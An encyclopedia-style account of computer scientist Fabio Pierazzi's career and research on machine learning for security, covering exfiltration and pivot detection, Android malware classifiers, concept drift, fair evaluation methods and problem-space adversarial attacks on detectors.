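# Fabio Pierazzi: career and research in machine learning for computer security

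## Studies in Modena and a research visit to Maryland, up to 2017

Fabio Pierazzi is an Italian computer scientist and an associate professor at University College London. He studies machine learning for computer security, particularly when people can trust programs that have learned to detect malicious software or network intruders. His first research, at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in northern Italy, was on databases and network traffic. He began studying malicious Android apps with colleagues he met through a 2016 stay at the University of Maryland.

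### Basic concepts

Malware is software written to do harm, such as an app that steals bank passwords. A detector must distinguish it from goodware, which is harmless software. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new items to classes such as these two. Its input is a list of numbers, called features, that describe each item. Han, Mandujano and colleagues (2023) give two typical examples in *The Android Malware Handbook*. One feature is 1 if an app calls a given Android function at least once and 0 if it never does, and another counts the calls.

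Suppose a classifier uses three features to check a torch app. The app requests permission to receive text messages (1) and to display windows on top of other apps (1), and it makes four calls to Android's library of buttons and text boxes (4). The list (1, 1, 4) is the numerical description the classifier receives, and it gives the app's position in the feature space. If most of the malware in the training examples requested both permissions and made few such calls, the classifier will label the torch app malware.

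A researcher tests the classifier on 1,000 apps, 100 of which are malware. It raises 80 alarms, and 60 of them are correct. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Recall, the share of malware caught, is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. It is high only when precision and recall are both high. A classifier that raised only one alarm, a correct one, would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.01 and an F1 score of about 0.02.

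Such scores can fall after the test. Next year's malware may steal login codes without requesting access to text messages, so the old examples would mislead the classifier. Researchers call this concept drift, a change over time in the data a classifier receives that makes it less accurate. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input or to training data that makes a classifier err. The torch app's developer, for example, could add hundreds of pointless calls to the button library so that the app's features resemble those of goodware while the theft continues.

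### Degrees and doctorate

Pierazzi took his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer engineering at Modena, both with the highest mark and honours according to AcademicJobs, a recruitment site whose profile of him dates from his later years at King's College London. He received the master's degree in 2013 and a PhD in computer science in 2017, according to an author biography in *Detection and Threat Prioritization of Pivoting Attacks in Large Networks*, by Apruzzese, Pierazzi and colleagues (2020). AcademicJobs is the only source here for the doctorate's start in 2014, its supervision by Michele Colajanni, and the thesis title, "Security analytics for prevention and detection of advanced cyberattacks".

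Colajanni had been a full professor of computer engineering at Modena since 2000 and ran the university's research centre on security and safety. Mirco Marchetti, a postdoctoral researcher at the centre, was the other regular co-author. Pierazzi's earliest papers were about cloud databases and had little to do with using machine learning to detect attacks. The CSAuthors publication list *Fabio Pierazzi* shows three from 2014: one on letting several users query encrypted data, one on the performance and cost of encryption, and one on detecting unauthorised changes to the data. By 2016 his papers' titles referred to "security analytics", the statistical analysis of logs and traffic for signs of attack.

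### Ranking hosts for signs of data theft

The main doctoral paper, *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2016), appeared in the journal *Computer Networks*. It addresses intrusions in which human attackers target a single organisation over a long period. Such an attacker typically gets in through a forged email, keeps a connection open to an outside machine, moves from computer to computer and finally sends data out. The paper focuses on that last step, known as exfiltration.

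Pattern-matching tools miss these intrusions because the attacker uses new vulnerabilities and ordinary encrypted connections. Looking for rare destinations does not help much either. In one day on the network that the team monitored, about two million outside addresses received one connection each and another million received two, partly because cloud services spread their traffic over many addresses. False alarms are also a problem. If one host in 10,000 is compromised and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the analyst gets about 100 false alarms for each real case. Marchetti and colleagues therefore ranked all the hosts every day instead of declaring any of them compromised, so that an analyst could start at the top and stop when time ran out.

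The input is flow records, short summaries of connections that give addresses, ports, protocol and volume but not content, so encryption is no obstacle. From the outgoing flows the system computes three features per internal host per day: megabytes uploaded, number of flows, and number of distinct outside addresses. A few hosts have enormous values on each feature. To make the three comparable, the system divides every value by a robust average of that feature over all hosts, (Q1 + 2 × median + Q3)/4, where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles. Each host is then a point in a three-dimensional feature space, and receives three scores:

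- **Position.** The distance between the host's point and the mean point of all hosts that day.
- **Movement.** The size of the host's relative change, (x − β)/β for each feature, where x is today's value and β the host's median over the previous two weeks.
- **Direction.** One minus the share of hosts that moved in the same direction that day. A jump in flows with a drop in destinations, for instance, is unusual.

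The final score is a weighted sum, in which a score with typically large values gets a smaller weight.

For a first test, the team chose an ordinary working day, 5 February 2016, and a host that uploaded about 4 MB that day, the median for the network. They added a fictitious theft of 40 GB, roughly the size of one database stolen from the dating site Ashley Madison. The host ranked first, whereas sorting by upload volume would have put it third. With 9 GB, the size of a password theft from Adobe, it ranked second instead of seventh. Much of the host's total in the 40 GB test came from the movement score. It normally uploaded 6.4 MB a day, so 40,004 MB gave (40,004 − 6.4)/6.4, or about 6,250. The direction score did not affect the order of the top ten, although Marchetti and colleagues credit all three scores for the host's first place. Under their formula, direction can add at most one point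 to the total, and the top ten totals that day ranged from 128 to about 6,500, with gaps of several points or more between neighbours.

A larger test covered 140 days. Each day the team chose seven hosts, ranging from those that uploaded the least to those that uploaded the most, and simulated a theft of between 50 MB and 10 GB from each in turn. The table gives the affected host's median position among roughly 10,000 hosts, first in the new ranking and then in a list sorted by upload volume.

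| Size of theft | Quiet host (1st percentile of uploads) | Median host | Busy host (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 42.5 / 353 | 117.5 / 323 | 225 / 129.5 |
| 500 MB | 5 / 54 | 17 / 53.5 | 48.5 / 51 |
| 5 GB | 1 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 10.5 / 9.5 |

The gain is large for quiet and moderately busy hosts, which make up most of the network, but it disappears for busy ones. For the busiest of the seven hosts, at the 99th percentile, the volume list did better on about two days in three. These results don't support the paper's statement that a theft of 500 MB a day "would be always detected". An analyst who checks 50 machines a day would find the busy host in the table on little more than half of the days, because its median rank is 48.5. The team also simulated all the thefts, because organisations that suffer such intrusions seldom release their data.

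One eight-core machine processed a day's 140 million flow records in under two minutes. Marchetti and colleagues also considered how an intruder might respond to the ranking, and concluded that the best choice is to steal data slowly from a machine that uploads more than most but is not among the top 1%. They thought an intruder would struggle to identify such a machine, since its rank depends on everyone else's traffic, but they did not test this. In a companion paper, *Countering Advanced Persistent Threats through Security Intelligence and Big Data Analytics* (2016), Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues combined such internal evidence with indicators from outside the organisation.

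### Following an intruder from machine to machine

The group also studied pivoting, which comes earlier in an intrusion than exfiltration, with Giovanni Apruzzese, then a doctoral student at Modena and later a co-author of a position paper with Pierazzi. In pivoting, an attacker who controls one internal computer passes commands through it to a second, and from there to a third that the attacker could not reach directly.

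Apruzzese and colleagues modeled the internal traffic as a graph with timestamped edges. A chain of flows counts as a possible pivot if each flow starts at the computer where the previous one ended, no computer appears twice, the flows are in chronological order, and no gap between consecutive flows exceeds a set limit. For example, if computer a contacts b at second 11, b contacts d at second 15, and d contacts e at second 30, then a–b–d is a possible pivot under a five-second limit, but the chain can't extend to e because the last gap is 15 seconds. The algorithm starts from single flows and extends them until no further flow meets the conditions.

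Administrators build such chains too, for legitimate remote access, so a second step ranks the results. Each chain gets between 0 and 1 point for each of five warning signs:

- connections that are new to the network
- involvement in scanning
- the number of separate local networks crossed
- unusual ports
- an abnormal amount of data

The data contained 657 million flows between 8,198 hosts over 160 days. With a one-second limit, every chain the algorithm found in the real traffic proved benign on manual inspection. The team then injected five kinds of simulated attack into each day. The algorithm found all of them, almost by definition, since it lists every chain within the limit. Ranking them was a harder test, and the attacks placed on average between first and about second. When the simulated attackers waited 2 to 15 seconds before passing on each command, the algorithm missed every attack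 with the one-second limit. Longer limits caught these attacks but also produced more false chains. The attacks still ranked in the daily top five on at least 93.8% of days.

### Maryland and Android malware

Pierazzi spent ten months of 2016 as a visiting research scholar in the computer science department of the University of Maryland, College Park, according to his biography in Apruzzese and colleagues. A long stay abroad was normal for the group. In a later call for doctoral students in security analytics, the *Scuola di dottorato in ICT* at Università di Modena e Reggio Emilia "highly recommended" at least six months in a foreign laboratory.

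The visit led to papers with V. S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist then at Maryland and later at Dartmouth College. One, "A Probabilistic Logic of Cyber Deception" (2017), is about a defender who answers an intruder's network scans with a mix of true and false results. The others are about Android.

*EC2* (Chakraborty, Pierazzi and Subrahmanian, 2020), first published online in August 2017, sorts malware into families, which are groups of variants that share code or behaviour. An analyst who knows a new sample's family can often adapt an existing signature instead of inspecting the sample manually. EC2 combines the outputs of classification and clustering. A classifier can only recognise families in its training data, and it does poorly on those with few examples. Clustering groups similar samples without labels, so it can also find families that nobody has named yet. Chakraborty and colleagues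 report that EC2 identified both large and small families accurately on two malware collections, DREBIN and the more recent Koodous, and did better than several baselines.

A second Android study focused on banking trojans, malware that poses as a harmless app to get at a victim's bank account. In *DBank*, Bai, Han and colleagues built a graph whose nodes are known trojans, goodware, and the packages into which Android groups its functions. Edges connect each app to the packages it calls, and connect packages that depend on one another. Each package gets a suspicion score. The simplest score is the share of trojans that call the package, divided by the sum of that share and the share of goodware that calls it. A package that 60% of trojans and 20% of goodware call would score 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A second score adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a package's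 suspicion also depends on the packages connected to it. An app's features summarise how heavily it calls packages at each level of suspicion, and DBank adds more familiar features such as the permissions the app requests.

DBank distinguished trojans from goodware with an AUC of up to 99.9% and false alarms on 0.3% of the goodware. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random trojan as more suspicious than a random harmless app. Distinguishing trojans from other malware was harder, with an AUC of 95.3% and 2.7% false alarms. Bai and colleagues first removed apps with identical features, because malware authors often repackage the same program under a new name, and having copies in both the training and test data would inflate the results. DBank also flagged two unlabelled apps that Google's Android security team confirmed as trojans. At the time of the report, none of the 63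 antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected the first, and only one had detected the second.

Even an attacker who had 90% of the training examples and used the same features found it hard to predict DBank's verdicts in the study. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could rewrite a trojan until it evaded detection. The trojans all dated from 2016 and 2017, so the accuracy figures also do not show how well DBank would perform once concept drift set in.

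### From network monitoring to malware

After his doctorate, Pierazzi stayed at Modena as a postdoctoral researcher for part of 2017. AcademicJobs dates his move to a laboratory in London to the same year. His earlier collaborations continued after the move. *DBank* lists his London affiliations, and King's College London's page *Dr Fabio Pierazzi* lists a 2020 paper on Android spyware whose co-authors include Colajanni and Subrahmanian.

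Pierazzi's research on Android apps shared several methods with the earlier work on network traffic. The Modena group worked from flow records because packet contents were too bulky to store and often encrypted. *DBank* likewise relies on features that are quick to extract, because a full analysis of one app can take an hour or two. In both settings the researchers described each item by its place in a feature space, compared it with a whole population, and gave some thought to what an attacker might know about the detector. The main difference was that the network data contained no known intrusions, so the group had to make up attacks and see how high they ranked. Android researchers already had collections of apps labelled as malware or goodware, so Pierazzi and his co-authors could train classifiers and count their mistakes.

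## Postdoctoral work with Lorenzo Cavallaro, 2017 to 2019

In London, Pierazzi joined the Systems Security Research Lab, which Lorenzo Cavallaro leads. Cavallaro combines machine learning with program analysis, the automated study of what code can do, to study threats to computer systems. According to USENIX's *Lorenzo Cavallaro, King's College London*, he joined Royal Holloway, University of London, as an assistant professor in 2012, became a full professor there in 2018, and then took a chair at King's College London. A later speaker biography, *Professor Lorenzo Cavallaro*, lists him at King's from 2018 to 2021 and then as leader of the same lab at University College London. Cavallaro's 2018 move came midway through Pierazzi's post, and Pierazzi's main paper from the period lists both Royal Holloway and King's as his affiliations.

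Feargus Pendlebury had the same two affiliations and shared first authorship with Pierazzi on that paper and on a later one about attacks. Johannes Kinder, then at Bundeswehr University Munich, had been writing about Android malware with Cavallaro since at least 2016, according to the publication list of the lab, known as S2Lab. The lab was already working on concept drift when Pierazzi arrived. In 2017 Roberto Jordaney, Cavallaro and others published Transcend, a method for detecting drift in malware classifiers.

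### How a test can inflate a score

By then, researchers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for some Android detectors. In *TESSERACT*, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that such scores were due in large part to unrealistic tests. They included their own earlier work in the criticism.

One problem is that tests can ignore when apps appeared. In ten-fold cross-validation, the usual test, researchers shuffle all their apps, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. The shuffle lets a classifier learn from apps of 2016 before it labels apps of 2014. Because malware comes in families of close variants, the training data will usually contain relatives of each test sample, whereas a detector in real use also meets new families. Training on newer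 apps and testing on older ones gives the same unfair help. A less obvious error is to collect goodware from one period and malware from another. The classifier may then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they call a recently introduced Android function.

The other problem is the share of malware in the test. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. On 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so its precision is 0.64 and its F1 score is 0.71. On 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, it raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 score rises to 0.89 even though the detector is no better.

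Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints on a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, such as a month, goodware and malware must come from the same time window.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in the real world.

Earlier researchers had proposed the rule about training apps, and the other two were new. For Android the team settled on 10% malware, a rough average of estimates that ranged from 6% to 18.8%. The rule on the malware share covers only the test data, so a developer may still train on a different mix. Training on more malware makes a classifier catch more malware but also raise more false alarms.

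### Area under time

Once the test apps are in chronological order, a detector has a series of scores instead of one. Pendlebury and colleagues condensed the series into the area under time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is the chosen measure (such as F1), N is the number of test periods, and f(xₖ) is the score in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. For example, if the F1 scores in three successive periods are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, the pairs average 0.85 and 0.70, so the AUT is (0.85 + 0.70)/2 = 0.775. A detector that scored 1 in every period would have an AUT of 1.

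The AUT does not show whether a detector is getting better or worse. Scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 also give 0.775, although that detector is improving. Pendlebury and colleagues planned to use the slope of the curve to separate detectors with similar AUTs.

### Re-testing three detectors

The team drew 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a large research collection gathered from Google Play and other app markets. The apps dated from 2014 to 2016, and 12,735 of them were malware. The team labeled an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it and as goodware if none did, and left out apps with one to three detections.

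They re-tested three published detectors. DREBIN, which shares its name with the malware collection, checks which permissions, function calls, web addresses and other components an app contains, and uses a linear boundary to separate malware from benign apps. MaMaDroid models the order in which an app's functions call one another. The third was a deep neural network that took the same input as DREBIN. The table gives F1 scores for DREBIN and MaMaDroid with 10% malware in both training and test data.

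| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the bottom row meets all three constraints. When the team kept the correct time order but used 90% malware in both the training and test sets, the scores rose back to 0.94 and 0.96. A program that labeled every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test, so those figures are almost meaningless. MaMaDroid's published 0.99 came from a setting with 86% malware.

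Over the 24 test months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for the neural network. MaMaDroid had the highest of the best scores reported in the original papers, but it came last in the realistic test. Missed malware accounts for most of the decline. MaMaDroid's AUT was 0.20 for recall and 0.77 for precision, meaning that its alarms were still mostly right but it missed most of the new malware.

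Pendlebury and colleagues also compared ways to slow the decline and the drawbacks of each. Retraining every month on all new apps raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.82, but required labelling 71,988 apps over two years. Labelling only the 1% of apps about which the classifier was least certain, 709 in all, raised it to 0.71. Setting doubtful cases aside for manual inspection raised it to about 0.72, but left more than 10,000 apps to inspect and made MaMaDroid slightly worse. Training MaMaDroid on a set that was half malware raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 without any new labels, but increased its false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

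### The longer test and the tool's spread

The software that applies the constraints and computes the AUT is also called TESSERACT. It works with classifiers built in two common Python libraries, as Pendlebury (2018) explained in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations*. In a journal version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) updated the software and doubled the Android data to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid and trained DREBIN and the neural network on apps from 2014 alone. Over the next four years of apps, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.50 and the neural network 0.49.

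The network, which led in the original paper, was ahead over the first two years, 0.64 to 0.61, but behind in the third and fourth. Kan and colleagues withdrew the suggestion that deep learning withstands drift better. They also added an option to compute the AUT over shorter windows, so that a single average would not hide such reversals. Their data also complicate the claim about inflated scores. Taking goodware and malware from different periods had raised DREBIN's score in the original experiment, but in theirs the score was lower, at 0.30 against 0.47 in the realistic setting. That error makes a result unreliable, but whether it raises or lowers the score depends on the data.

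Kan and colleagues found less drift outside Android. A detector of malicious Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and a detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. The researchers acknowledged that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear.

The team entered the software in the 2024 artifact competition of ACSAC, a computer security conference. Until that year researchers had to fill in a form to get the code, and 108 institutions in 24 countries had done so. In the entry, *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) reported 415 citations of the original paper by September 2024. They listed 78 citing papers that removed at least one of the two kinds of bias from their own tests, including 27 that removed both. Ten papers used the AUT. The collaboration also led to a broader catalogue of pitfalls in security research, published in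 2022.

### The 2025 reassessment

Pierazzi and Cavallaro later helped to show that a researcher can satisfy all three constraints and still get a flattering result by choosing the right dataset. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, which both satisfy the constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. Transcendent incorporates the original TESSERACT apps. All five detectors tested did better on APIGraph. When trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015, for example, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.90 on APIGraph and 0.69 on Transcendent.

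Of the five possible causes Chow and colleagues examined, app markets had the largest effect. APIGraph takes its goodware from Google Play and most of its malware from a separate repository, so a classifier can learn where an app came from instead of what it does. To test this, the team trained DREBIN on goodware from Google Play and malware from other markets. Its F1 score was 0.90 when the test goodware and malware came from the same markets as in training, and 0.08 when the team swapped the markets. Even when all the training apps came from Google Play, DREBIN's score fell from 0.78 on Google Play apps to 0.27 on apps from elsewhere. Chow and colleagues recommend taking goodware and malware from the same market and reporting results for each market separately.

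The choice of training year also affected the results. On Transcendent, the neural network had an AUT of 0.52 when it was trained on 2016 apps and tested on 2017 apps, but 0.82 when it was trained on 2017 apps and tested on 2018 apps. DREBIN's AUT varied less, from 0.64 to 0.79. Chow and colleagues call this effect temporal luck. To account for it, they move the training year forward step by step and report the mean and standard deviation of the AUTs, which gives 0.70 ± 0.06 for DREBIN and 0.68 ± 0.11 for the network.

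Chow and colleagues also advise against the dates that *TESSERACT* used. Pendlebury and colleagues had dated each app by the last change to its main code file, and these dates matched VirusTotal's first-seen dates for all 25,000 apps they checked. Chow and colleagues regard both as creation dates, which may not show when an app reached users. They found that AndroZoo had added many malicious apps years after their creation dates, so a sample of "2015 malware" depends on when a researcher draws it. When they re-sorted Transcendent by the date AndroZoo collected each app, the performance of all five detectors declined through 2017 and early 2018, whereas it had appeared stable under the old dates. However, they verified the collection dates only for Google Play, where the median delay was five days, and about half of Transcendent's malware comes from other markets.

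The last two causes concern how much malware a dataset contains. A stricter antivirus threshold leaves less malware to sample and skews the sample towards some markets. In AndroZoo, 44% of malware has at least four detections, but only 14% has 15. Chow and colleagues therefore kept the threshold of four. They also calculated that a representative sample for 2014 to 2018 would need about 390,000 apps, more than either dataset holds.

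The three constraints still hold after this reassessment, and Chow and colleagues applied them to a new set of 159,839 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. The best detector on these apps had a mean AUT of only 0.59, so drift remains a serious problem. The original ranking is less certain, because the gap between DREBIN (0.58) and the neural network (0.64) in *TESSERACT* came from a single training year and is small compared with the changes a different year can produce. Chow and colleagues also note that the 10% malware share may be out of date.

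### Attacks that must produce a working app

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) turned from drift, which happens without anyone targeting a particular detector, to deliberate evasion in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Pierazzi was a lecturer at King's by the time the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020.

Much research on adversarial attacks takes place in the feature space, where a list of numbers, x, represents each item. The attacker looks for a change, δ, that makes the classifier accept x + δ as harmless. With images this is close to a real attack, because an attacker can alter each pixel independently. With software there is no general way to turn the altered numbers back into an app, because many programs can share one list of features and some lists match no program.

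An attacker might calculate that changing the torch app's features from (1, 1, 4) to (0, 1, 4) would make it pass as goodware. But the first number shows whether the app has permission to receive text messages. If the malware steals login codes from those messages, removing the permission ends the theft, so the attacker could build the modified app but would have no use for it.

Pierazzi and colleagues call the world of real objects the problem space, and set out four kinds of constraint that an attack there must meet:

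- The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The altered object must keep the behaviour that matters, which for malware means the malicious function.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive ordinary processing, such as software that strips out unused code.

Meeting these constraints also changes other features. A new function call needs valid parameters and supporting code, which may show up in the classifier's input. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, written η, so the real app's features are x + δ + η. The attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, and it may make the app look more or less suspicious.

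The paper proves two results about when an attack exists. First, a real attack is possible only if a feature-space attack is possible under the constraints that apply there, so a defender who could rule out the feature-space attack would be safe from the real one. Second, the converse holds under the further assumption that the attacker can turn any permitted change in the feature values into a valid change in the object. This is often true for images but usually not for software.

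Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They attacked two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its reliance over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. They split the apps at random, against the advice in *TESSERACT*, to separate the effect of the attack from that of drift.

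Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, while Sec-SVM, its hardened version, caught only 4,108. Every altered app evaded its target, whether DREBIN or Sec-SVM, and producing one took a few minutes on average. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the program-analysis software failed. The team designed the changes to leave malicious behaviour intact and checked that the altered apps installed and started, but did not test every function. Both targets examine code without running it, so the result does not extend to detectors that monitor apps as they run. Pierazzi and colleagues shared the attack code only with other researchers, through a private repository.

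## Lecturer at King's College London from 2019

In September 2019 Pierazzi became a lecturer in cybersecurity in the Department of Informatics at King's, according to AcademicJobs, the only source for most of his duties there. He ran the MSc in Cyber Security from autumn 2020 and led the effort that got it certified in 2021 by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency. He became deputy head of the cybersecurity group in September 2022 and received a Faculty Student Support Award in 2024.

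His main grant is a £390,000 New Investigator Award from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, according to King's College London's *Five King's scientists win prestigious New Investigator Awards* (2023). The award helps early-career researchers set up a group. His project, "XAdv: Robust Explanations for Malware Detection", aims to show analysts how a detector reaches its decisions so that they can check them and fix errors faster. The announcement gives no start or end date. He is a lecturer in its text but a senior lecturer in the profile link below it, which suggests a later promotion.

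Concept drift remained one of his main subjects. His King's College London staff profile lists two 2021 papers on it, one about network intrusion detection and the other about adapting malware detectors without new labels. A larger paper covered when a detector should give no answer.

### Declining to classify unfamiliar apps

*TESSERACT* compared remedies for drift, including setting doubtful apps aside for an analyst. Transcend, the 2017 method from Cavallaro's lab, picks out apps that differ too much from the training examples, but it was too slow for large datasets. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020), by Barbero, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Cavallaro, presented a faster version called Transcendent. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

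The method needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse an app fits the class the classifier has chosen for it. For DREBIN, the score depends on the app's distance from the linear boundary between malware and goodware. The closer the app, the higher the score. The system then compares the new app with reference apps of the chosen class and computes a p-value:

p = (reference apps with a score at least as high as the new app's) / (all reference apps of that class)

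Suppose the classifier labels the torch app goodware, and the system has 100 harmless reference apps. The torch app is stranger than 97 of them, so its p-value is 0.03, the share of reference apps that are at least as strange. If the threshold is 0.05, the system sets the app aside. An app stranger than only 60 of the 100 would have a p-value of 0.40 and keep its label. The p-value measures how unusual the app is for its class, so a value of 0.03 does not mean the label has a 97% chance of being wrong.

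Malware and goodware have separate thresholds. To choose them, the team tested random pairs of thresholds on held-out training apps. They kept the pair that gave the highest F1 score on accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15% of all apps. Without this limit, a detector could score almost perfectly by classifying only the easiest apps.

Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training app. Barbero and colleagues estimated that, at ten minutes per retraining, this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time in their experiment. The quickest version of Transcendent reserves one part of the training data as reference apps and needed 11.5 hours. A more thorough version, which took about 36 hours of processor time, divides the data into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each with a different part as its reference. It accepts a label only if more than half of the classifiers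 do.

The team also replaced the original test, which had simulated drift by joining two malware datasets and so made unfamiliar apps too easy to spot. They took 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, applied the *TESSERACT* constraints, trained DREBIN on the first year and tested it on the next four. Without rejection, the AUT for F1 was 0.44 in the quick version and 0.48 in the ten-part version. On accepted apps, it was 0.76 and 0.95. Thresholds on the classifier's own probability estimates raised the ten-part version's AUT only from 0.46 to 0.53.

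The 0.95 describes only the apps on which the detector gave a verdict. The system rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and the share it rejected grew as drift worsened. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so the workload seems manageable for a stream of this size. For the quick version, the F1 score on rejected apps was zero in every month, which means that the detector would have caught none of the malware among them. This does not support their conclusion that every rejected app would have received a wrong label, because the F1 score ignores goodware that a detector labels correctly. Some of the rejections may therefore have been unnecessary.

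Some rejected items can be handled without an analyst. In the researchers' example, a website that suspects an account is fake could require proof of identity if the classifier's verdict passes the threshold, and only a CAPTCHA if it does not.

### A catalogue of pitfalls

*TESSERACT* had dealt with errors in tests of malware detectors. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for similar errors across the whole field in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Pierazzi co-wrote the paper with Pendlebury and Cavallaro, also from the London group; Daniel Arp, then at Technische Universität Berlin; Erwin Quiring, Alexander Warnecke and Konrad Rieck, then at Technische Universität Braunschweig; and Christian Wressnegger in Karlsruhe. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, according to the publication list of King's College London's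 Systems Security Research Lab.

Arp and colleagues define ten pitfalls and group them by the stage of research at which they occur.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem |
| Data | Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time |
| Design | Data snooping | The classifier learns from information it would not have in practice, such as future apps |
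| Design | Spurious correlations | The classifier learns a shortcut, such as the network region most attacks in the data came from |
| Design | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Researchers leave out simpler or existing methods from the comparison |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides errors that matter in use |
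| Evaluation | Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget that false alarms can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare |
| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits |
| Deployment | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the classifier itself |

To find out how common these were, the team went through ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and picked 30 that relied heavily on machine learning. The topics ranged from malware and network intrusion to online scams and cheating in games. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third joined the discussion to settle disputes. When in doubt, they decided in favour of the paper. Agreement between reviewers before these discussions was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level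 expected by chance. The team revised the definitions twice, and each time the reviewers rechecked the papers they had finished.

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them and data snooping in 73%. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate performance measures each affected more than half. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. The sample included DREBIN, which team members Arp and Rieck had helped to create.

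Arp and colleagues then asked 135 authors from the 30 papers for their views. The 49 who replied, from 13 of the papers, agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall. The average was 2.77, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. Most respondents (62%) thought inappropriate performance measures were easy to avoid, but they did not think this of every pitfall, and 44% had no opinion either way about data snooping.

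The team measured the effect of some pitfalls in four case studies, because finding a pitfall in a paper does not show how inaccurate the paper's results are.

### What an Android detector learned

The Android study used AndroZoo, a collection of apps that *TESSERACT* also used. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus engines come from Chinese markets. A dataset assembled without accounting for this will therefore contain goodware mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

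The team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to the first and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. They trained and tested a linear classifier on each, once with DREBIN's features and once with those of another detector, OPSEQS.

| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
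|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With DREBIN's features, the classifier missed about 4% of the malware in the first dataset and 15% in the second. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, hardly changed. A program that labelled every app harmless would have an accuracy of 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, so accuracy reflects little of the increase in missed malware.

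The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards labelling an app harmless. The classifier had partly learned which market an app came from. The study did not account for the apps' dates, so all the scores in the table are probably too high, but the comparison between the two datasets still holds. The comparison was also an early sign of the much larger market effects that Chow and colleagues measured in 2025.

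### Simple methods as a check

In two of the other case studies, a simple method did better than a neural network. One of these networks, VulDeePecker, looks for security flaws in source code. Its dataset had 116 code snippets with a buffer (a block of memory) of size 32, and 115 of them had no flaw, so a model could use the size alone to guess that a snippet was safe. A linear classifier that counted short sequences of symbols had about one-eighteenth as many parameters as VulDeePecker. At the same rate of false alarms, it found 96% of the flawed snippets, while VulDeePecker found 82%.

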